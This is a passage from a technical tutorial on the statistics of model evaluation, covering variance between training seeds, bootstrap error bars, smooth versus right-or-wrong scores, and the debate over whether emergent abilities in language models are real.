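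Using fewer runs makes the estimated standard deviation less reliable. If scores are roughly normal, its relative error with s runs is about 1/√(2(s − 1)), which is 10% for 50 runs, 24% for ten and 50% for three.

### Lucky seeds on CIFAR-10

Small networks train quickly enough for much larger experiments. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of four training lengths, changing only the seed. The networks trained longest, for 64 epochs (passes through the training data), averaged 94.42% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst differed by 1.4 points.

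To find out whether the lucky networks were really better, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. Networks in the top quarter on one half would be expected to beat the average on that half by roughly a quarter of a point. On the other half, they were only 0.02 points better than average.

This is what would happen if a network's mistakes on different images were independent. Let εᵢ be the share of networks that get image i wrong. With independent mistakes, the variance of accuracy on m test images is

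(1/m²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

The formula has the same form as the one for answer noise, with training runs in place of repeated answers. It predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. The prediction for a pair of images was also close. Of the networks, 36.2% classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified the other correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did.

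Independent mistakes average out over a large population of images, so they cause almost no variation in population accuracy. Jordan proves that the variance left over after subtracting them is an unbiased estimate of the variance in population accuracy:

m/(m − 1) × [observed variance − (1/m²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

For 64 epochs, this gives a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. The variance in population accuracy was therefore about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set. With only 4 epochs of training, most of the variation was real:

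| Training | Standard deviation on the test set | Standard deviation of population accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 |

The last two rows come from another experiment by Jordan, who fine-tuned BERT-base and the larger BERT-large 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular task.) Fine-tuning BERT-large is known to be unstable, and different seeds produced models that genuinely differed in quality. Rerunning the training and keeping the model that scores best on a validation set is therefore worthwhile for BERT-large, but for BERT-base it would mostly select a model that scored well by chance.

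Jordan's other exception is a test whose items differ from the training data. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, population accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on the usual test images, 0.071 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test, and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Networks trained with different seeds may therefore look interchangeable on a familiar test but differ in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Jordan does not identify the cause of the larger variation.

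For a classifier with two categories, Jordan also gives a way to predict the spread from a single run. Suppose a share q of the networks assigns an item to category 1. Such networks tend to be calibrated as a group, so about a share q of the items like it really belong to category 1. The average error rate on these items is then 2q(1 − q), while the variance of the right-or-wrong score on each is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. If population accuracy hardly varies, the variance of accuracy on m items is therefore about

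error rate/(2m)

With a 10% error rate on 10,000 items, the standard deviation between seeds would be about 0.22 points. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-category tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it explained 99.6% of the variation in standard deviation across them. But the formula can't be used to detect an unstable training recipe, because it assumes that population accuracy is stable.

All of these results concern seeds. Jordan didn't resample the training data, which could add variation of its own.

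### Seeds in language models

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten language models with 7 billion parameters each. The models saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Madaan and colleagues conclude that seed variation is generally well below the 95% interval for a single model. But they compare one standard deviation between seeds with half the width of the interval, which is 1.96 standard errors. Dividing by 1.96 makes the two comparable:

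| Benchmark | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from items |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| HumanEval | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| GSM8K | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, completing the answer text | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Seed variation is the larger of the two on five of the 14 tests in the study. Independent mistakes can't produce this, because the average of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) is never more than a(1 − a). Population accuracy on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard must have differed between seeds, unless the ten seeds happened to be unusually spread out. On MMLU, the models were still close to guessing, scoring 25.9% on four-option questions. When they had to complete the answer text instead of choosing a letter, they scored 37.5%, and their scores varied much less between seeds.

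van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent across seeds except for two runs of the largest model. Both of those runs had sudden spikes in their training loss. Seeds with similar accuracy still disagreed about individual questions: by the end of training, Cohen's kappa between their answers was only about 0.5. This fits Jordan's finding that seeds mostly change which items a model gets wrong, and have less effect on how many.

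Training runs vary by about the same amount whichever random choice the developer changes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the seeds of a model with 300 million parameters, using five runs for each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 with new initial weights, 0.0072 with a new data order and 0.0082 with both. If the two sources had been independent, the combined figure would have been about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but Jordan's replication of earlier work also indicates that training is so sensitive to its starting conditions that any small change can produce most of the variation.

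Fine-tuning can be much less stable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason in Greek. Three runs of the same recipe with different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 items, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They put the sampling error from the items at ±3.4 points. In the low-scoring run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. The difference between seeds was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

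With three runs, the 95% interval for that standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The scores also look more like two normal runs and one partial failure than like ordinary noise. A developer in this position needs to know how often training fails, and three runs are too few to establish that.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also calculate how many seeds a comparison of two recipes needs. For a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level, each recipe needs about

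2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ]²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ = 4.4, a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 runs per recipe and a difference of 3.2 points takes 40. A stable recipe needs far fewer. With σ = 0.25, two runs per recipe would be enough to detect a difference of one point, provided σ was known in advance.

When a model is built in stages, the measured variance between runs depends on which stages the developer repeats. *GSLM2* (2026) describes language models for speech, which first need an encoder to turn sound into a numerical representation. The encoder's training accounted for about 67% to 98% of the variance between runs, depending on the test, so rerunning only the language-model stage would have missed most of it.

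The largest language models are too expensive to train twice. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes instead using the standard deviation of scores across the last few checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from a single training run. This requires only some extra evaluation. But it can't show how often a run fails, so it wouldn't reveal the problem with a recipe like the Greek one.

### Why resampling the training data can fail

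Retraining on resampled data has a statistical weakness as well as a practical one. Bühlmann (2011) shows the statistical weakness in *Discussion on "Adaptive confidence intervals for the test error in classification"*, using a single item that lies exactly on the decision boundary.

Take a classifier like the one in the earlier threshold example, which predicts 1 for an item if its estimated threshold t̂ is below the item's value x. If x equals the threshold that training would reach with unlimited data, t̂ is normally distributed around x, so it falls below x for half of all possible training sets. The prediction is then 1 with probability ½, and its variance is ½ × ½ = 1/4.

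The developer has only one training set and one t̂, and the thresholds from resampled data centre on that t̂ instead of on x. If t̂ landed Z standard errors above x, a resampled threshold falls below x with probability Φ(−Z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bootstrap variance is then

Φ(−Z) × [1 − Φ(−Z)]

| Position of t̂ | Resampled models that predict 1 | Bootstrap variance | True variance |
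|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly at x | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 standard error from x | 16% or 84% | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 2 standard errors from x | 2% or 98% | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The bootstrap variance is therefore random and never exceeds the true value of 1/4. Over many training sets, Φ(−Z) is uniform between 0 and 1, so the bootstrap variance averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, which is a third too low. More training data don't reduce this bias for this item, because the errors of t̂ and of the resampled thresholds shrink at the same rate.

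Accuracy averages over many items, and usually few of them lie this close to the boundary. As the training set grows, the threshold becomes more precise and fewer items are in doubt. So the problem is most serious for small training sets and for populations like the one Laber and Qian simulated, in which many items can lie on or near the boundary at once.

Bagging, which averages the resampled models' predictions, doesn't depend on getting the variance right. It reduces the variance in Bühlmann's example from 1/4 to 1/12, but it doesn't give an error bar for the original classifier.

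### Small data sets with no separate test set

Laber and Murphy studied the setting where these problems are worst. For example, a researcher who wants to predict relapse from a clinical study of 30 patients may have none to spare for a test set. The researcher must then use the same 30 patients to train a classifier and to compute an interval for its error rate on new patients.

The error rate on the training data is easy to calculate. What is uncertain is the gap between that rate and the true one. Because of the step-like score, bootstrapping the gap directly is unreliable, so Laber and Murphy bootstrap an upper bound on it that changes more smoothly. The bound is the largest value, over all classifiers f of the chosen type, of

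(gap for f) × min(1, 1 + α × [L(f*) − L(f)])

L is the smooth loss that training minimises, such as squared error, measured on the training data. f* is the classifier that training would reach with unlimited data, and α is a scaling factor that increases with the number of examples. A classifier that fits the data at least as well as f* gets a weight of 1. The weight decreases gradually for classifiers that fit worse, and those that fit much worse don't affect the result. The fitted classifier has the lowest loss, so its weight is 1 and the bound is at least as large as its gap.

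Nobody knows f* or the true error rates, so for each resample Laber and Murphy use the fitted classifier in place of f* and the original data in place of the population, and then compute the bound. The interval extends on each side of the training error by the 95% quantile of these values.

They tested the method with linear classifiers on 12 real and simulated data sets, drawing 1,000 training sets from each. The table gives the lowest and highest coverage of the 95% intervals across the data sets:

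| Training examples | Laber and Murphy's bound | Plain quantile bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 96.1% to 100% | 40.6% to 96.4% |
| 50 | 97.2% to 100% | 7.2% to 96.0% |

None of the five other methods they tried reached 95% on every data set either. The tradeoff is wider intervals, which averaged 43 to 62 percentage points with 30 examples, depending on the data set. A separate test set of 30 items with 80% accuracy would give a Wilson interval about 28 points wide.

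The bootstrap's intervals could be in the wrong place as well as too narrow. On the heart-disease data, where its coverage was lowest, they were misplaced even though they were slightly wider than Laber and Murphy's.

Laber and Murphy's later method in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals for the Test Error in Classification* focuses on the items near the boundary. Wei and Nobel (2011) explain it in *Discussion of "Adaptive Confidence Intervals for the Test Error in Classification"*. A statistical test identifies the training items whose side of the boundary is in doubt. The method then finds the highest and lowest error rates that any linear classifier could have on those items, and widens the bootstrap interval accordingly. If no items are in doubt, the interval does not change.

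In Wei and Nobel's simulations with 30 training examples and few features, a standard bootstrap interval had 80% to 87% coverage. A simplified version of the adaptive interval had 96% to 100% coverage, but was about twice as wide in most cases. Wei and Nobel trace much of the bootstrap's low coverage to overfitting, so the step-like score is only part of the problem. A classifier makes fewer mistakes on its training data than on new data, which makes the interval's upper limit for the error rate too low. With 50 or more features, that limit was high enough to include the true error rate in only 2% to 8% of simulations.

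Laber and Murphy's two methods have been worked out only for fairly simple classifiers, and neither is practical for a language model. An evaluator with a separate test set does not need them.

### Adding training variation to item noise

A claim about a training recipe needs an error bar that includes both sources of variation. Let τ be the standard deviation of population accuracy between models trained with the same recipe. If the training and test data are independent, an unusually easy test set is no more likely to go with a good model than with a bad one, so the variances add up. For one model with accuracy a on m items:

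variance = τ² + a(1 − a)/m

Averaging the scores of s training runs on the same items divides the first term by s. It also reduces the part of the second term that comes from runs failing on different items, but the effect of the items' shared difficulty remains. The total is therefore at most τ²/s + a(1 − a)/m. For a score of 82%, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| τ | 1 run, 200 items | 1 run, 10,000 items | 5 runs, 10,000 items (at most) |
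|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4.4 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 2.0 |

On a 200-item test, most of the uncertainty in a stable training recipe's score comes from the choice of items, so retraining the model is a waste of money. A developer whose recipe is unstable needs more training runs before adding items will help.

A common mistake is to use the observed spread of retrained models' scores as τ. That spread includes independent mistakes on the test items, which the second term also covers, so they are counted twice. In Jordan's 64-epoch experiment, the item standard error is 0.23 points. Using the observed spread of 0.149 as τ gives a total of 0.27, while the correct τ of 0.033 gives 0.23. To estimate τ from s runs, the developer can use Jordan's formula, but has to multiply each estimated εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) by s/(s − 1), because estimates from a few runs are too low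 on average. When τ is small, the resulting variance estimate can be negative, in which case the runs show no sign of real differences in quality.

Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap serves the same purpose. It draws training seeds with replacement, separately draws test items with replacement, and averages the scores of the drawn models on the drawn items. It also works for scores that have no simple variance formula. But it needs a reasonable number of seeds. With only three, it underestimates the training part of the standard error by 18%, for the same reason that bootstrapping very small groups of items gives standard errors that are too small.

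To compare two training recipes, a developer can often pair the runs, for example by applying a change to several pretrained models and comparing each with its unchanged version. Anything the two versions share cancels out, as item difficulty does when two models are scored on the same test. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of the standard recipe averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a group of tests. Training first on artificial data raised these scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single seed could have suggested either that the extra training helped or that it hurt.

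This sum requires independence, which fails when test items leak into the training data or when the same patients are used for training and testing. Kallus and McInerney's upper bound, which adds the two standard errors, is then safer, but it can't correct a score that a leak has raised.

A report about one released model needs neither retraining nor the τ² term. The term is needed when the report attributes the score to a method or a data set, or when the developer will retrain the model before users get it.

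Training variation can still distort a released model's score if the developer chose among several runs by test score. With Jordan's 64-epoch recipe, the best of ten seeds would score about 0.23 points above average on the test set, but only about 0.01 points above average in population accuracy. Scoring the chosen model on new items removes this bias.

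## Replacing right-or-wrong scores with smooth ones

A smooth score changes gradually with the model's parameters instead of jumping between 0 and 1. Evaluators use smooth scores for two reasons. The first is to give accuracy a slope, so that the delta method can estimate training variation without dozens of retraining runs. This works only on large tests. The second is to reduce noise, because a grade of 0 or 1 discards most of the information in the model's probabilities. This works well for short answers, but the smooth score measures something other than accuracy and can rank models differently.

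### Turning the step into a ramp

The per-item score is a step from 0 to 1 at a margin of zero. An evaluator can replace the step with a ramp of total width h. For an item with margin M:

smooth score = ½ + M/h, but never below 0 or above 1

Any smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 can replace the right-or-wrong score. Items with large margins keep their old scores, and items near the boundary get partial credit. Sampling answers has a similar effect, and the temperature controls the width of the curve.

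In the earlier threshold example, the classifier predicts 1 above a threshold of 0.4, and the true slope of its population accuracy is 0.2. With h = 0.2, only items between 0.3 and 0.5 affect the estimated slope. Raising the threshold helps the items labelled 0 and hurts those labelled 1, so

estimated slope = (items labelled 0 in the window − items labelled 1 in the window)/(m × h)

On a test of 100 items, the window contains about 20, typically 12 labelled 0 and 8 labelled 1, which gives an estimate of (12 − 8)/20 = 0.2. The split varies from test to test, so the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.22 and may have the wrong sign. With 10,000 items, the standard deviation is about 0.02.

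For this ramp, the estimate is exactly the difference between the observed accuracies at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, divided by 0.2. It therefore has the same noise that made nearby thresholds hard to compare. But with smoothing, one gradient computation gives the slope for every parameter, while comparing scores takes at least one extra test run per parameter.

The noise is roughly 1/√(mh), so a wider window is less noisy. The price is bias, because a wide window averages the slope over a longer stretch of the curve. The threshold example hides this: its slope changes at a constant rate, so the errors on the two sides cancel. Suppose instead that an item's label is 1 with probability x². The true slope at 0.4 is then 0.68, and the estimates behave like this:

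| Width of the ramp | Bias | Noise with 100 items | Noise with 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.0004 | 0.44 | 0.044 |
| 0.2 | −0.007 | 0.21 | 0.021 |
| 0.8 | −0.107 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

Of these three widths, 0.8 gives the smallest total error with 100 items and 0.2 gives the smallest with 10,000. In general, the bias is proportional to h² and the variance to 1/(mh), so the best width is proportional to the number of items to the power −1/5. With 100 times as many items, the best window is about 2.5 times narrower, and the error in the slope falls by a factor of about 6 instead of the usual 10.

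Econometricians met this problem with the maximum score estimator, which Charles Manski introduced in 1975. It chooses the coefficients that predict the most yes-or-no choices correctly. Because it maximises a step function, its estimates converge slowly and are not normally distributed even in large samples. In 1992 Joel Horowitz replaced the step with a smooth curve whose width shrinks as the sample grows, which made the estimates converge faster and become normally distributed in large samples. Horowitz used smoothing to get better coefficients, but an evaluator who smooths accuracy must also choose a width.

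If the threshold has a standard error of 0.05, the delta method should give a standard error of 0.010 for the population accuracy. The slope estimated from 10,000 items is accurate enough to give this result. With 100 items, the formula squares a very noisy slope, and the resulting variance is on average more than twice the correct one. This error matters little in the threshold example, because item noise dominates on 100 items. When a model has many parameters, however, the noise in every component of the gradient adds to the total error.

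The evaluator should use the ramp only to find the slope and still report ordinary accuracy. In the threshold example, a ramp of width 0.2 lowers the expected score from 74% to 73.7%.

### The implicit delta method

Even a good slope leaves the problem of the enormous matrix. Kallus and McInerney avoid both the matrix and the explicit gradient by retraining the model once with a slightly altered objective. Let ψ be the result that needs an error bar, such as an average cost on a set of test cases. Their implicit delta method has four steps:

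1. Train the model by maximising the sum of the log-likelihoods of the n training examples, and compute ψ.
2. Add λ × ψ to that sum, where λ is a fixed number such as 1.
3. Continue training from the fitted parameters until the new objective reaches its maximum, and compute ψ again.
4. Divide the increase in ψ by λ. This is the estimated variance.

The added term favors parameters that give a higher ψ, but moving away from the peak of the log-likelihood worsens the fit to the training data. Near the peak, moving the parameters by δ lowers the total log-likelihood by (n/2) × δᵀIδ, where I is the Fisher information, and raises the added term by λ × gᵀδ, where g is the gradient of ψ. The sum of the log-likelihood and the added term is largest at δ = λI⁻¹g/n. This move increases ψ by λ × gᵀI⁻¹g/n, which is λ times the delta-method variance, so even a small λ changes ψ a lot when the data determine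 it only loosely.

The simplest example is a model with one parameter, the chance p of a right answer. Suppose 164 of 200 answers are right and each answer is treated as a coin toss, with ψ = p and λ = 1. Ordinary fitting maximises 164 log p + 36 log(1 − p) and gives p = 0.82. Adding p to this sum moves the maximum to p = 0.820736. The square root of the increase, 0.000736, is 0.0271, or 2.7 points, the same as the binomial standard error.

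Kallus and McInerney prove that λ can stay constant as the training set grows. In one of their tests, values below 0.01 did poorly, probably because of rounding errors, while 0.512 gave a more accurate variance than the ordinary delta method. They also timed the method against 50 bootstrap refits, using a network with a single hidden layer of 50 units:

| Data set | Implicit delta method | 50 bootstrap refits |
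|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 39 seconds | 806 seconds |
| Waveform | 129 seconds | 2,334 seconds |
| Satellite | 111 seconds | 3,192 seconds |
| MNIST | 303 seconds | 7,164 seconds |

The method was 18 to 29 times as fast, and its intervals had good coverage. But these tests measured average cross-entropy on held-out data, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct category. Because cross-entropy is smooth, the experiment doesn't show whether the method works for accuracy.

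The paper has a theorem for scores without a derivative, but it doesn't cover accuracy. Its main example is unmet demand, the amount by which customers' orders exceed a shop's stock. That score has a kink where stock equals demand, but it never jumps. The theorem requires the per-item score to be Lipschitz, which means that when the parameters change, the score changes by at most a fixed multiple of the size of that change. A right-or-wrong grade fails this condition because an arbitrarily small change in the parameters can move it from 0 to 1.

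If the developer retrains by following gradients, λ times the accuracy has a gradient of zero, so the parameters don't move and the estimated variance is zero. Kallus and McInerney suggest gradient-free search methods for results that come from a simulator, but these don't work for accuracy either. On 100 items, accuracy moves in steps of 0.01, so with λ = 1 the estimated variance can only be 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The corresponding standard errors are 0, 10 and 14 points, while the correct standard error in the threshold example is 1 point.

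A developer could apply the method to the ramp, which is Lipschitz for any fixed width as long as the margins change smoothly with the parameters. The interval would then be for smoothed accuracy, so it would carry the bias that smoothing introduces. A harder problem is measuring the change in ψ from the second training run, since a standard error of 1 point corresponds to an increase of only 0.0001. Large models rarely settle that precisely. *Signal and Noise* reports that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters.

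The Delta Variances method of Schmitt and colleagues needs no second training run. It computes the Fisher matrix once and reuses it for any quantity derived from the model's predictions. But it assumes bounded second derivatives, which also rules out right-or-wrong scores because they jump. Smoothing the score satisfies this assumption with a useful bound only if the curve is wide enough, because halving the curve's width quadruples its largest second derivative.

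### Scores from the model's probabilities

An evaluator with a released model doesn't need a slope, but may still want a less noisy score. If the test offers a list of possible answers and the model assigns a probability to each, three smooth scores are common:

- The probability of the correct answer.
- The log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of that probability.
- The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others). Lower is better.

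Here they are for one question with four options. Each list gives the probability of the correct answer first. The grade is for a model that always picks its most probable option.

| Probabilities | Grade | Probability of the correct answer | Log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1 | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.48 |
| 0.40, 0.60, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.72 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Tie | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.75 |
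| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 1.92 |

The log-likelihood has no lower limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate its average. The Brier score can't exceed 2.

Miller recommends the first of these scores for tests that the model answers with a single token. The probability of the correct token is exactly pᵢ, the model's chance of getting the item right when it samples at temperature 1. Using pᵢ in place of a sampled grade removes all the answer noise, which reduces the variance of the average from (B + W)/m to B/m. One pass through the test is then as precise as the average of unlimited passes with sampled grades. The general formula for fractional grades gives the standard error from the spread of the pᵢ across items. The gain is larger in a paired comparison of two models, where answer noise is usually a bigger share of the total variance.

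Miller limits this advice to tests without chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to the right answer 70% of the time, and the model is practically certain of its conclusion once it has written the reasoning. The probability of the correct final token is then close to 1 in 70% of runs and close to 0 in the rest, so it is as noisy as the grade. The real pᵢ is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, and the evaluator can only estimate it by running the item several times. Longer answers are difficult even without reasoning, because many wordings or programs may be correct, and the probability of one reference answer is then only a small part of pᵢ.

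### When a smooth score changes the ranking

Suppose every question on a test has two options, and model A gives each correct answer a probability of 0.51. If it always picks the more probable option, its accuracy is 100%, but the mean probability it gives the correct answers is 51%. Model B gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on 60% of the questions and 0.01 on the other 40%.

| | Model A | Model B |
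|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when picking the more probable option | 100% | 60% |
| Mean probability of the correct answer | 51% | 59.8% |
| Mean log-likelihood | −0.67 | −1.85 |
| Mean Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.78 |

B has the higher mean probability, but A leads on every other score. Both rankings are valid. A model's mean probability is its accuracy when sampling at temperature 1, where A does little better than a coin flip. The first row is the relevant one for a buyer who will run the models at temperature zero.

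The table also shows that smooth scores differ from one another. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) describes the Brier score as strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities it actually believes. The log-likelihood is also strictly proper, but the plain probability is not. Under plain probability, a forecaster who believes an answer has a 60% chance of being right expects to score 0.52 by reporting 60% and 0.60 by reporting 100%. Mean probability therefore favours overconfident models such as B.

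### Smooth scores for comparing small models

Developers often train small models on several candidate data sets, then use the best data set to train a large model. This works only if the test reliably distinguishes between the small models. *Signal and Noise* rates tests by their ratio of signal to noise. The signal is the difference between the best and worst scores in a group of similar-sized models, divided by the group's average score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by its average.

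The paper compares each test's usual score with bits-per-byte, which is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, in bits, divided by the number of bytes in that answer. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 1/4, the negative log-likelihood is 2 bits and the answer is 5 bytes long, so the score is 0.4 bits per byte. The table gives the ratio for models with a billion parameters, and how often the ranking of two data sets at 150 million parameters matched their ranking at a billion.

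| Test | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits-per-byte | Rankings that matched, usual score | Rankings that matched, bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
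| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

The improvement was greatest on mathematics and programming, where models this small solve almost nothing and their accuracy is mostly noise. Bits-per-byte raised the share of matching rankings on 90% of the 30 tests. On 73% of them, it also reduced the error in predicting the score of a 13-billion-parameter model. But that error rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading test, and from 3.5% to 18.6% on a set of Jeopardy questions.

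The noise in the ratio is variation between checkpoints with the items held fixed, so these results don't mean that bits-per-byte has a shorter error bar for population accuracy. The paper counts a match when the data sets are in the same order for the small and large models on the same score. Bits-per-byte at 150 million parameters is a good guide to bits-per-byte at a billion, but the results don't show whether the chosen data set will also produce the most correct answers.

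*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews evidence that smooth scores often track ordinary ones closely. Across 31 language models and 12 benchmarks, bits per character had a correlation of about −0.95 with benchmark scores. In DataDecide, the collection of small models that *Signal and Noise* also used, likelihood-style scores made results on five well-known tests more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target model's computing power.

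Comparisons between model families need more care. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) shows that bits-per-byte depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, although many papers describe it as independent. The score is the number of tokens per byte multiplied by the number of bits the model uses per token. Take two models that have learned nothing and give every token the same probability. The first has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens that average 4 bytes, so it uses 15 bits per token, or 3.75 bits per byte. The second has 131,072 tokens that average 5 bytes, so it uses 17 bits per token, or 3.4 bits per byte. The second scores better only because of its tokenizer. Checkpoints of a single model don't have this problem because they share a tokenizer.

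### The dispute over sudden gains in ability

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which large language models have and small ones lack. They argued that these abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small models. This matters for safety because a dangerous ability might then appear without warning. Whether the abilities really appear suddenly has turned out to depend partly on whether they are measured with a right-or-wrong score or a smooth one.

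Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from the score. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, a model must get all ten right, and each token is right independently with probability p. The chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰. If each model in a series has half the loss per token of the one before, then p = exp(−loss) gives:

| Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
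|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first model on, while the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the early progress even harder to see. On 200 items, the first model would score exactly zero about 94% of the time, and a reader might conclude that it lacks the ability. The Clopper-Pearson interval for a score of zero would run from 0 to 1.8%, which guards against that conclusion.

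They tested the argument on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Accuracy on sums and products with four or five digits jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under one of two scores, exact match or a right-or-wrong grade for multiple choice. When they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, the jumps in the LaMDA model family disappeared. They also created jumps on purpose in image models, for example by counting a group of images as correct only if the model classified every one correctly.

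The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how many tasks used those two scores. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also objects to the formula the 2023 paper used to search for jumps. It divides the range of the scores by a typical step between neighbouring models, and the 2023 paper looked for values above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5, despite the jump from 20% to 90%. The survey adds that some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, still show discontinuities under the smoother scores.

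Which score matters also depends on what the user needs. Someone who needs a sum has no use for an answer with nine correct digits out of ten, so for them the sharp rise in exact matches is real. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best score depends on human preferences, and they don't claim that language models can't have emergent abilities. They argue that the jump need not reflect a sudden change inside the model, and that a smooth score could have given advance notice of it.

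Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found cases where a smooth score showed no early sign of improvement. They trained more than 30 models on the same data mixture and plotted test results against training loss. On MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese tests, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the turning point remained when they used the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score.

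The Brier score improved before the turning point, but Du and colleagues explain why this is not evidence of ability. With four options, equal probabilities give a Brier score of 0.75, while a model that is certain of a random option averages 1.5. Such a model can therefore halve its score by spreading its probability equally, without learning any answers. Its probability of the correct answer stays at 25% on average. A smooth score can thus improve without any gain in ability, just as a right-or-wrong score can miss a real gain. Du and colleagues found the start of a gradual climb rather than a leap, so their result is stronger evidence that gains are unpredictable than that they are sudden.

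Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, with six other researchers, later found a limit to their own remedy in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They traced each step in calculating a multiple-choice grade for five model families and 12 benchmarks, and measured how closely the score on each question tracked the computing power used in training. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Only about 40% did after they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 1. Switching to the Brier score did not restore the correlation, and converting the probabilities to grades lowered it further.

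The cause is the probability the model gives to the wrong answers. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.4, the model gets the question right when the other three options share the rest equally, and wrong when one of them gets it all, as in the first two rows of the four-option table. The log-likelihood is predictable because it leaves out the wrong answers, but for the same reason it can't determine the grade. To forecast accuracy, a developer also has to forecast the wrong answers' probabilities on each question.

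Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, bring variation between training runs into the dispute. They reset the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B to random weights and continued training it with 80 different seeds. When 10% of the training data came from MMLU, the runs split into two groups. One group failed to give answers in the required format and scored near 0%, and the other scored 25% or more. The runs still split in two when scored by log-likelihood instead of accuracy. All 80 runs of a model three times as large scored roughly at the guessing level or above.

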